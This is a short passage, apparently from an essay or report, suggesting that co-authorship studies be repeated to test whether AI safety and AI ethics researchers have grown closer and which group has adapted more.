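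Roytburg and Miller could repeat their count of co-authors in a few years to see whether joint conferences had brought the two groups together. Repeating Silva and Oduro's count would also be worthwhile. If collaboration rose but safety papers still never named the communities at risk, ethics researchers would probably have adapted more than safety researchers.
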